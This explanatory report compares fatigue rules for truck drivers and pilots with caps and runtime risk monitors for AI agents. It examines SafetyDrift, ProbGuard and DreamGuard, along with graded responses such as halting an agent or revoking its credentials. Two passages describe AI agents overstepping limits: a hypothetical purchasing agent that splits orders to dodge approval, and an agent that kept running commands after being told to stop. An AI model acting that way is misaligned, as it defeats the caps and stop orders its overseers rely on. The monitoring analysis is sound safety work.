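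Australia's heavy vehicle law identifies ten functions in the "chain of responsibility", including employing the driver, scheduling the trip, sending the goods, receiving them and loading the truck. According to *Regulatory Advice* from NHVR, the national truck regulator, anyone who performs one of these functions must eliminate or minimise safety risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty applies even if nobody has objected. A company cannot delegate it, and sharing it with others does not reduce it. The maximum penalty for the worst breaches was about A$3.5 million for a company in 2023, and five years in prison for an individual.

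Australian courts have also held parties other than the driver liable. NHVR's *Transport company and schedulers fined $210,000 in NSW Supreme Court* (2022) reports that, in a case over driver fatigue and speed, a company was fined A$180,000 and its managing director and a scheduler A$15,000 each. In a case that did not concern hours, a timber company that had consigned a container was fined A$75,000 after the truck carrying it rolled over, according to myosh's *A consignor of timber goods has pleaded guilty*.

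Amendments that took effect on August 1, 2026, give drivers legal authority to stop if fatigue, illness or stress makes them unfit to continue. They also require businesses to make sure their practices do not encourage unfit driving (NHVR (2026)). If operators ignore orders to stop, the regulator can take them to court. AFMA's *Court backs NHVR action over repeated prohibition notice breaches* describes a case in which a company and its director together had to pay A$100,000 and the regulator obtained its first court injunction.

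The Australian duty applies to a bad schedule before any driver has to risk a job by objecting. It is vague, though, so a business can check its compliance with an 11-hour cap more easily than with "reasonably practicable". The convictions show that the law can be enforced against schedulers and customers, but not that it has reduced crashes.

### Developer, deployer and user

Suppose the architecture firm's purchasing agent runs on a model from an AI company. As the deployer, the firm connects the model to tools and sets the caps. The office manager, who is the user, tells the agent to furnish a new meeting room by five o'clock. The agent splits a large order into small ones to avoid waiting for approval.

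A law like the US coercion rule would hold nobody responsible, because the agent raised no objection and has no job for anyone to threaten. A shared duty, in which each party is responsible for what it controls, fits better.

| Party | What it controls | What a shared duty might require |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | training, testing, documentation | test what the model does when a limit blocks its task, and disclose the results |
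| Deployer | tools, caps, logs, credentials | enforce caps outside the model and respond to alarms |
| User | goals, deadlines, approvals | avoid setting jobs that the agent can finish only by breaking a limit |

In this case, the firm that deployed the agent would bear most of the responsibility, because it could have added up orders to the same supplier. The developer would bear more if it had found in testing that the model splits orders and had told nobody. The manager's share would also grow if the agent had warned that the deadline was impossible.

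One weakness is that a developer may have thousands of customers and cannot see each one's limits. Another is that each of the three responsible parties may assume that another is checking. In its guidance to the freight industry, NHVR warns businesses not to assume that others are meeting their duty.

### IndiGo and the new pilot rules

Enforcement becomes harder when stopping an operator would hurt the public. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), tightened pilots' duty rules in two steps in 2025. In July, it raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48. On November 1, it cut the landings allowed on a night duty from six to two and extended the definition of night by an hour, to 06:00.

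The DGCA had published the rules in January 2024, but IndiGo, which carries more than 60 percent of the country's domestic passengers, did not have enough pilots rostered to meet them. In November, it cancelled 755 flights because of crew shortages and the duty rules. From December 3 to 5, it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, disrupting travel for more than 300,000 people. Other Indian airlines worked under the same rules without comparable disruption, so the limits alone do not explain IndiGo's cancellations and delays.

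On December 5, the DGCA exempted IndiGo from the new night rules until February 10, 2026. It also let all airlines count pilots' leave as weekly rest again. A pilots' association objected that this put safety at risk. Days later, the government ordered IndiGo to cut its schedule by 10 percent.

In January, after an inquiry, the DGCA blamed poor preparation and schedules with too little slack, and fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.4 million. Most of that was a charge of 3 million rupees, about $33,000, for each of the 68 days of its exemption, from December 5 to February 10.

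The exemption got passengers moving, but by removing protection from pilots on night flights, it rewarded the airline that had prepared least. The regulator had little choice because of IndiGo's size. The conditions limited the damage, since the exemption covered particular rules, had an end date and came with a smaller schedule, which reduced the need for it.

A firm that depends on one agent could face similar pressure. If halting the purchasing agent would leave the office without supplies, the manager will be tempted to lift the cap. The firm can reduce that pressure by keeping a manual way to order and by testing any new limit on last month's orders before it takes effect. An exemption should raise one named cap to a set amount until a set date, and someone who is not judged on completed orders should have to approve it.

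### Graded responses to an agent

Halting an agent is also unnecessary for most alarms. The firm can deny one call, reduce the agent's permissions, ask a person, halt the agent, or revoke its credentials, meaning the keys and tokens that give it access to other systems. The best response depends on q, the probability that the alarm is real:

expected cost = q × (loss that remains if the alarm is real) + (1 − q) × (cost if it is false).

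These invented figures are for a suspicious order:

| Response | What it stops | Cost of a false alarm | Loss if the alarm is real | Cheapest when q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the call | that order | $5 | $1,000 | below 5% |
| Reduce permissions | all orders from new suppliers | $40 | $300 | 5% to 39% |
| Halt the agent | all of its work | $200 | $50 | 39% to 91% |
| Revoke credentials | all access, even by someone who stole a key | $600 | $10 | above 91% |

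Denying a call leaves the largest loss because the agent, or an attacker steering it, can try another route. Revoking credentials is the most disruptive because other software may share them, and someone has to issue and install new ones.

The value of asking a person depends on how carefully they review the request. Suppose asking costs $20 in time and delay. If the reviewer investigates properly and cuts the loss to $200, asking is the cheapest response when q is between about 2 and 55 percent. If the reviewer approves most requests with little scrutiny and the loss stays at $900, asking is never the cheapest. Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, which is closer to the second case.

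False alarms make q lower than one might expect. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 89 percent of dangerous actions and 0.5 percent of harmless ones, only 15 percent of its alarms are real. At that level, the firm should reduce the agent's permissions rather than halt it at every alarm, which would interrupt harmless work about once every four days at 50 actions a day.

A second alarm whose errors were independent of the first's would raise q to 97 percent, enough to justify revoking credentials. But two alarms about the same unfamiliar supplier may both stem from one mistake in the approved list, in which case the second adds almost no information. The firm should escalate quickly only when the alarms come from different kinds of evidence, such as a blocked call and a mismatched receipt.

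Delay can cancel the benefit of a strong response, as it did for the slow circuit breaker in Mohammadi's simulation. Revocation can also take effect late, because many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time. An agent with a one-hour token might keep working for up to an hour after the firm revokes it. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this delay, as does having the policy engine check a list of revoked agents before every call.

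A halt must also be enforced from outside the model. Summer Yue's agent kept running commands after she told it to stop, much as a driver can leave an unwatched weigh station. Unlike a driver's ten-hour stop, the halt should not expire on its own. It should still allow the steps needed to leave a task in a safe state.

### Incident-reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report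 and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Both laws apply to long-running agents only through the models they run on. Neither limits how much an agent may do in a day or over its lifetime. An agent that leaked one client file a month for three years would not normally trigger a report under either law. If those files contained personal information, data-breach laws might require the architecture firm to notify its clients.

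The developer must report serious incidents, but the evidence is often in the deployer's logs. To meet a 72-hour deadline, the developer therefore needs contracts that require its customers to report them to it promptly.

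## Limits that adjust to measured risk

Most limits that inspectors and policy engines enforce are fixed numbers, but risk varies with the hour and the task. US rules let a truck driver spend 11 hours at the wheel whether the last hour falls at noon or 3 a.m. Some regulators now let companies depart from fixed hour limits if they measure and manage fatigue instead. Researchers have built monitors for AI agents that estimate, before each step, the chance of a violation later in the episode.

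### From sleep history to a score

People are usually least alert between about 02:00 and 05:00. Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues (2021) point out in *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* that anyone who works in the early hours will be tired to some degree, however well they have slept. According to *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, Europe's aviation regulator has found that fixed limits are not enough for night shifts and other disruptive schedules.

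*Fatigue in Aviation* raises another criticism, that fixed limits put a sharp boundary on a risk that rises gradually. In 1933, an association of US aviation doctors proposed cutting pilots' monthly maximum from 110 flying hours to 85, but a pilot is hardly more tired in the 86th hour than in the 85th.

A biomathematical model estimates fatigue from a person's sleep, work pattern and body clock. Real models rely on data from sleep-deprivation experiments. This invented one is much simpler:

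score = 2 × S + A + C.

S is the number of hours by which the person's last sleep fell short of eight, and A is the number of hours awake since then. C is a body-clock term, 5 × (1 + cos(15° × (t − 4))), where t is the time of day in hours. It rises from 0 at 16:00 to 10 at 04:00. Here are three drivers, each six hours into a shift:

| Driver | Last sleep | 2 × S | A | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
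| Day shift, at noon | 8 h, until 05:00 | 0 | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Night shift, at 03:00 | 8 h, until 20:00 | 0 | 7 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| Night shift, at 03:00 | 6 h, until 15:00 | 4 | 12 | 9.8 | 25.8 |

A rule that limits hours treats all three drivers the same. The model gives the first two different scores only because of the time of day, and the third driver scores highest because they slept briefly and woke long before the shift.

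*Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* reports that existing models predict fatigue with moderate success. However, they describe an average person, so they miss individual differences in how much sleep people need and how they respond to losing it. They also do not account for the type of task. Their predictions depend on accurate sleep times, so some users collect these with wrist sensors instead of asking people.

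### Running a fatigue risk management system

A model is usually one part of a fatigue risk management system (FRMS), a data-driven programme that manages fatigue by measuring and predicting it, within or in place of fixed hour limits. At a trucking company, it might work like this:

1. Predict: a model scores every shift in the draft roster.
2. Schedule: planners move the shifts with the highest scores, or add protection such as a nap or a second driver.
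3. Measure: during the work, the company collects sleep records, reaction tests and signs such as hard braking.
4. Investigate: after an incident or a report of fatigue, staff look for causes in the schedule before blaming the driver.
5. Revise: the company changes the roster, the threshold or the model to fit what it has learned.

Under an FRMS, a company also considers the consequences of a mistake. A tired person might be safe to do paperwork but not to drive, so the company can sometimes reduce the risk by changing people's tasks instead of their hours.

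A fatigue risk management system depends on honest reports from staff, because most sleep happens where the employer can't see it. Sprajcer and colleagues warn that such a system is unlikely to work if staff expect punishment for admitting fatigue. It would also be of little use to shipping companies that tell crews to adjust their rest records.

A threshold can also become a target for schedulers. Suppose the company allows no score above 20. A planner could move the third driver's six hours of sleep to between 17:30 and 23:30, which lowers the final score to 19.4. This is an improvement, but it leaves almost no margin for error, because the score would be 21.4 if the driver slept for only five hours. Software that selects the cheapest permitted roster may also raise the scores of easy shifts towards 20, which would increase average risk without breaking the rule. It is unclear how often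 this happens. In one interview study in the review, two of 12 organisations saw potential for abuse of an FRMS.

### Exceptions within an outer limit

Under international aviation standards, an airline can either follow fixed limits set by its government and manage any remaining fatigue as it would other hazards, or ask the government to approve a fatigue risk management system (FRMS). US rules combine the two approaches by setting fixed limits for all airlines but allowing an airline to exceed them if it can show that its alternative is safe.

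Australia had three tiers of truck hours until August 2026. These were the main limits for solo drivers, from NHVR:

| | Standard | Basic Fatigue Management | Advanced Fatigue Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | anyone | accredited operators | accredited operators |
| Work in 24 hours | 12 h | 14 h | tailored |
| Continuous rest in 24 hours | 7 h | 7 h | tailored |
| Work in 14 days | 144 h | 144 h | tailored |

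The Basic tier allowed longer days but did not allow more work per fortnight. It also capped "long/night" work, meaning any work between midnight and 06:00 or beyond 12 hours in a day, at 36 hours a week. A fixed limit can therefore take some account of the body clock.

On August 1, 2026, a single scheme replaced the Basic and Advanced tiers, though existing accreditations can run alongside it for up to three years. According to NHVR's *Alternative Compliance Accreditation*, an operator must submit a safety case and its fatigue risk management system, and must show that its proposed hours are at least as safe as standard ones. Regardless of the safety case, a solo driver may not work more than 15.5 hours in 24 and must have at least seven hours of continuous rest. When one operator asked about its existing approval for six-hour rests on some nights, the regulator replied that it could no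 longer approve such rests.

The regulator scores proposed schedules on seven principles. A consultation draft, NTC's *Ministerial Standard for alternative compliance hours*, gives each principle a score from 0 to 3, with higher scores for greater risk. This example applies the draft to five 13-hour shifts in a row, each with two hours of breaks, followed by a weekend off:

| Principle | 06:00 to 19:00 | 16:00 to 05:00 |
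|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift spent resting (15%) | 1 | 1 |
| A break from driving every three hours | 1 | 1 |
| Time off between shifts (11 hours) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance to sleep at night | 1 | 3 |
| Shifts that end between midnight and 06:00 | 0 | 3 |
| Length of shift | 2 | 2 |
| Days between longer breaks | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 13 |

Both schedules contain 11 hours of work a day, but the night version scores five points more. Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, which is an advantage over a biomathematical model. The equal weights are a convention, though, and the draft describes the scores as only indicative.

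In practice, few operators may need tailored hours. NHVR's *HVNL Industry Information Session* lists ten ready-made schedules that cover about 97 percent of accredited operators, so the scheme looks much like a longer list of fixed limits. Four of the ten allow 15.5 hours of work in 24, which is the outer limit. This suggests that an outer limit can become a normal setting, although drivers will not necessarily work that long every day.

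Sprajcer and colleagues favour hybrids of this kind. They suggest a lower and an upper value for each limit, for example 8 and 12 hours for a shift. Shifts below the lower value need no extra controls, those in between need additional protection, and those above the upper value are probably too risky to permit. Such a scheme could also let a regulator tighten old limits that are too loose, because companies with a good case could still apply to exceed them. But a small company might get the longer hours without the staff or money to manage the fatigue, which would amount to deregulation.

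### Five evaluations

There is little evidence on whole systems. Of the 231 documents that Sprajcer and colleagues reviewed, only five evaluated a complete programme, and only two of those programmes clearly included a formal risk assessment, the core of an FRMS.

| Group | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters at 34 stations | half the stations, chosen at random, got sleep education, blackout shades and a nap policy | 49% reported sleeping longer, compared with 23% at the other stations |
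| 36 intensive-care nurses | before and after | less self-reported fatigue |
| 77 truck drivers | before and after a programme that included treatment for sleep apnoea | better sleep, fewer near misses and accidents |
| 12 transport organisations | interviews | six reported better safety |
| 40 pilots on 80 long-haul flights | flights beyond the standard limits under an FRMS, and flights within them | no worse on sleep, mental performance or sleepiness |

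The first three programmes may have worked because of shades, naps and medical treatment, all of which a company could also provide under fixed limits on hours. The truck programme produced no reported improvement in schedules. Only the pilot study directly tested whether an FRMS can make up for longer hours. Its result is encouraging, but 80 flights are far too few to detect a difference in accidents.

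Sprajcer and colleagues argue that a whole fatigue risk management system (FRMS) probably works because its parts do. That is reasonable if a company adds the parts to its existing limits, but less convincing if the company is allowed longer hours in exchange, because the extra fatigue could cancel the benefit. None of the studies of working hours in the review compared fixed limits with a risk-based system.

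### A proposal for readiness-based truck hours

In *Rethinking hours of service*, Vaidya (2026) proposes going further in US trucking. A continuous readiness score would combine sensor data on the driver's eye movements and heart rate and the truck's lane position. An alert driver in a truck with modern driver-assistance systems could drive past the 11-hour limit, while a driver whose attention was declining would have to rest immediately.

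Vaidya, a software engineering manager at Meta, has patented technology for measuring operator readiness and used to work for companies that sell fleet-monitoring systems. The article estimates that one extra hour a day would bring in over $20,000 a year in revenue per truck and pay for $10,000 of equipment in under six months. But after subtracting the $7,000 in extra wages that the article also predicts, the equipment would take almost nine months to pay off, before counting fuel.

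Measuring alertness addresses a real weakness, since drivers in sleep-restriction experiments often failed to notice how impaired they were. The article's safety evidence, an improvement of about 80 percent in safety metrics at large carriers with video monitoring, is less relevant because it concerns monitoring in general and does not test whether monitored drivers are safe for a twelfth hour. A driver who seems alert now may also be drowsy an hour later, possibly far from safe parking. If a high score earned more driving time, carriers and device makers would have a reason to inflate it, as some allegedly did with electronic logs.

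### SafetyDrift: a Markov chain of risk levels

Agents do not get tired, so a monitor for them needs to track a different history, such as the data an agent has read and the tools it has used. Tail-risk budgets measure the possible harm from the next step, whereas the monitors described here estimate risk further ahead.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules use these to assign one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. If the architecture firm's agent reads a confidential client file, it moves to "mild". Saving a summary leaves it there, but emailing the summary to an outsider moves it straight to "violated".

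The researchers then counted how often agents moved between levels and modeled these moves as a Markov chain, in which the odds of the next level depend only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning that an agent can't leave it, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
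| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A safe agent can't violate a rule in one step, but it can in two, by passing through either "mild" or "elevated". The chance is

0.32 × 0.13 + 0.14 × 0.07 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

For an agent that is already at "mild", the two-step chance adds three possibilities: a violation on the first step, a step at "mild" followed by a violation, and a step at "elevated" followed by a violation. That gives 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235. Repeating the calculation gives the chance over longer horizons:

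| Current level | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 5% | 27% | 53% |
| Mild | 13% | 24% | 45% | 65% |
| Elevated or critical | 7% | 14% | 30% | 52% |

"Mild" looks more dangerous than "critical" because the table combines different types of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps, but in system administration and debugging tasks the chance was below 5 percent from any starting level. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each type of task and intervenes when the chance of a violation within a set number of steps passes a threshold.

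Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent commits a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from the design of the chain, which has no state for finishing the task safely. Real agents usually stop, and the runs in the study averaged about eight steps.

The data came from 357 simulated runs of 40 tasks, all with Claude Sonnet. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent, with false alarms on 38.2 percent.

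A much simpler rule, flagging runs by task type, might have done as well as the monitor. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with six of the 157 technical runs. If the test set had the same proportions, flagging every communication and data-handling run would have caught 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs, the same scores as the monitor. The chain may still help time interventions, but these results do not show that it detects more than the type of task.

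Some of the violations may also have been harmless. The classifier detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but does not check whether the email contained any of that data. More than half the test runs involved a violation. If only one run in 100 did, and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 13 would be real.

Looking up a probability takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond, but a language model must first classify about 15 percent of steps. If each classification takes as long as the judge in the comparison, the average delay is closer to 90 milliseconds per step, which is still small for most agents.

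### ProbGuard: learning the chain for each job

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns a separate Markov chain for each setting. Experts choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and the monitor uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from one state to another.

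In the paper's example, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 recorded steps, or about 17 percent. Some possible moves never appear in a small sample, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every permitted move. With four permitted moves, one that never occurred in 184 steps would get a probability of 1/188, or 0.5 percent, instead of zero.

Before each step, ProbGuard calculates the chance that the run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, the software can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider. The researchers tested both on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

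| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the robot prevented 38 unsafe outcomes per 100 tasks, but 49 fewer tasks were completed. Warnings prevented 27 unsafe outcomes with only 12 fewer tasks completed, which is a much better tradeoff if the remaining unsafe outcomes are tolerable.

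ProbGuard also gave advance warning of the violation in all seven scenarios with a self-driving system, which does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but some warnings came too late to be useful, including one a hundredth of a second before the violation. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also flagged every safe drive, so its alarms could not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

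The team used 30 runs per task or scenario, but the strongest statistical guarantee would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks. Even that guarantee would not cover a badly chosen set of facts, so more data would not help if the experts forgot to record whether a pan was on the stove. With stored results, each check takes under 50 milliseconds for household tasks and about 100 for driving.

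### DreamGuard: immediate and accumulated risk

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written states with a small neural network. The network keeps a running summary of the episode, predicts the situation after the proposed action, and produces two scores. One estimates the immediate hazard, such as an action that would leak a password. The other estimates accumulated risk, as when an agent has found an internal file and copied it to a shared folder but has not yet published the link.

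To teach the second score, the researchers labelled the steps before a hazard as partly risky, with more weight on the later ones. At run time, the system averages the accumulated score in two ways, over recent steps and over a longer fading history, and combines both averages with the immediate score. Leaving out the system's weights, the rule is

combined risk = 1 − (1 − immediate) × (1 − recent) × (1 − longer-term).

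If the immediate risk score is 0.1, the recent average is 0.5 and the longer-term average is 0.4, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.73. The system might hold this action because of the accumulated risk, although it would allow the action based on the immediate score alone.

The developer sets the thresholds using safe runs. For a target of 5 percent false alarms, the developer could take 99 safe runs, note the highest combined score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of those scores. About one safe run in 20 should then trigger an alarm, as long as future safe runs resemble the original 99.

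Lin and colleagues trained the system and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift's runs, then applied it unchanged to three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (held-out runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

The last three rows are the better guide to a new deployment. False alarms were eight times as common on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, where the type of task already predicts most violations. The researchers recommend recalibrating, and fresh safe runs from the new setting would probably help. The software takes about 25 milliseconds per call, while some guardrails based on language models needed several seconds.

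### Fixed and adaptive limits compared

SafetyDrift's results suggest that fixed step limits for agents have the same problem as fixed hours. A cap of five further steps would leave a mild agent with an 85 percent chance of a violation in a communication task, but would interrupt debugging work for almost no benefit. An adaptive limit can allow more steps when the risk is lower.

But a table of fixed limits can do some of this too. Airline rules already set shorter duties for pilots who start at night, and the architecture firm could require approval for every outside email while letting an agent edit drawings freely. Flagging two types of task may perform as well as SafetyDrift's monitor on SafetyDrift's own test, so a firm should try such a table before adopting anything more complicated.

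Fixed limits are also easier to audit. To check a cap of 15.5 hours in 24, an auditor needs only an accurate log. To check an adaptive limit, the auditor also needs the version of the model, its inputs and the threshold in force at the time. Even then, the auditor can confirm only that the software followed its estimate, not that the estimate was right.

People can loosen either kind of limit under pressure. The US government raised the limit on truck drivers' hours when fuel costs rose, and India exempted IndiGo from its new night rules. Both changes were public and had an end date. By contrast, an operator might change a monitor's threshold on a busy afternoon. In the ProbGuard tests, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 doubled both the completed tasks and the unsafe outcomes, and a manager judged on completed tasks would notice the extra completed tasks sooner. The firm should log every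 threshold change and have a second person approve it, as it would for a spending cap.

In Australia, evidence of good fatigue management can raise a driver's daily limit from 12 hours to as much as 15.5. If an AI agent's monitor could loosen limits in the same way, the agent would get extra freedom whenever the monitor missed a risk. At DreamGuard's detection rates on unfamiliar benchmarks, this would happen in about a quarter of unsafe runs.

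Alternatively, the monitor could only tighten limits:

limit in force = the smaller of the fixed cap and the monitor's cap.

The purchasing agent could then spend up to $200 on an ordinary order, or $50 after reading an unfamiliar web page. If the monitor failed to detect the page, the $200 cap would still apply, so the firm would be no worse off than without the monitor. False alarms would delay some orders. Under the allowance of 50 client documents, the monitor could hold a suspicious email for review, but it should never raise the allowance, however low the measured risk.
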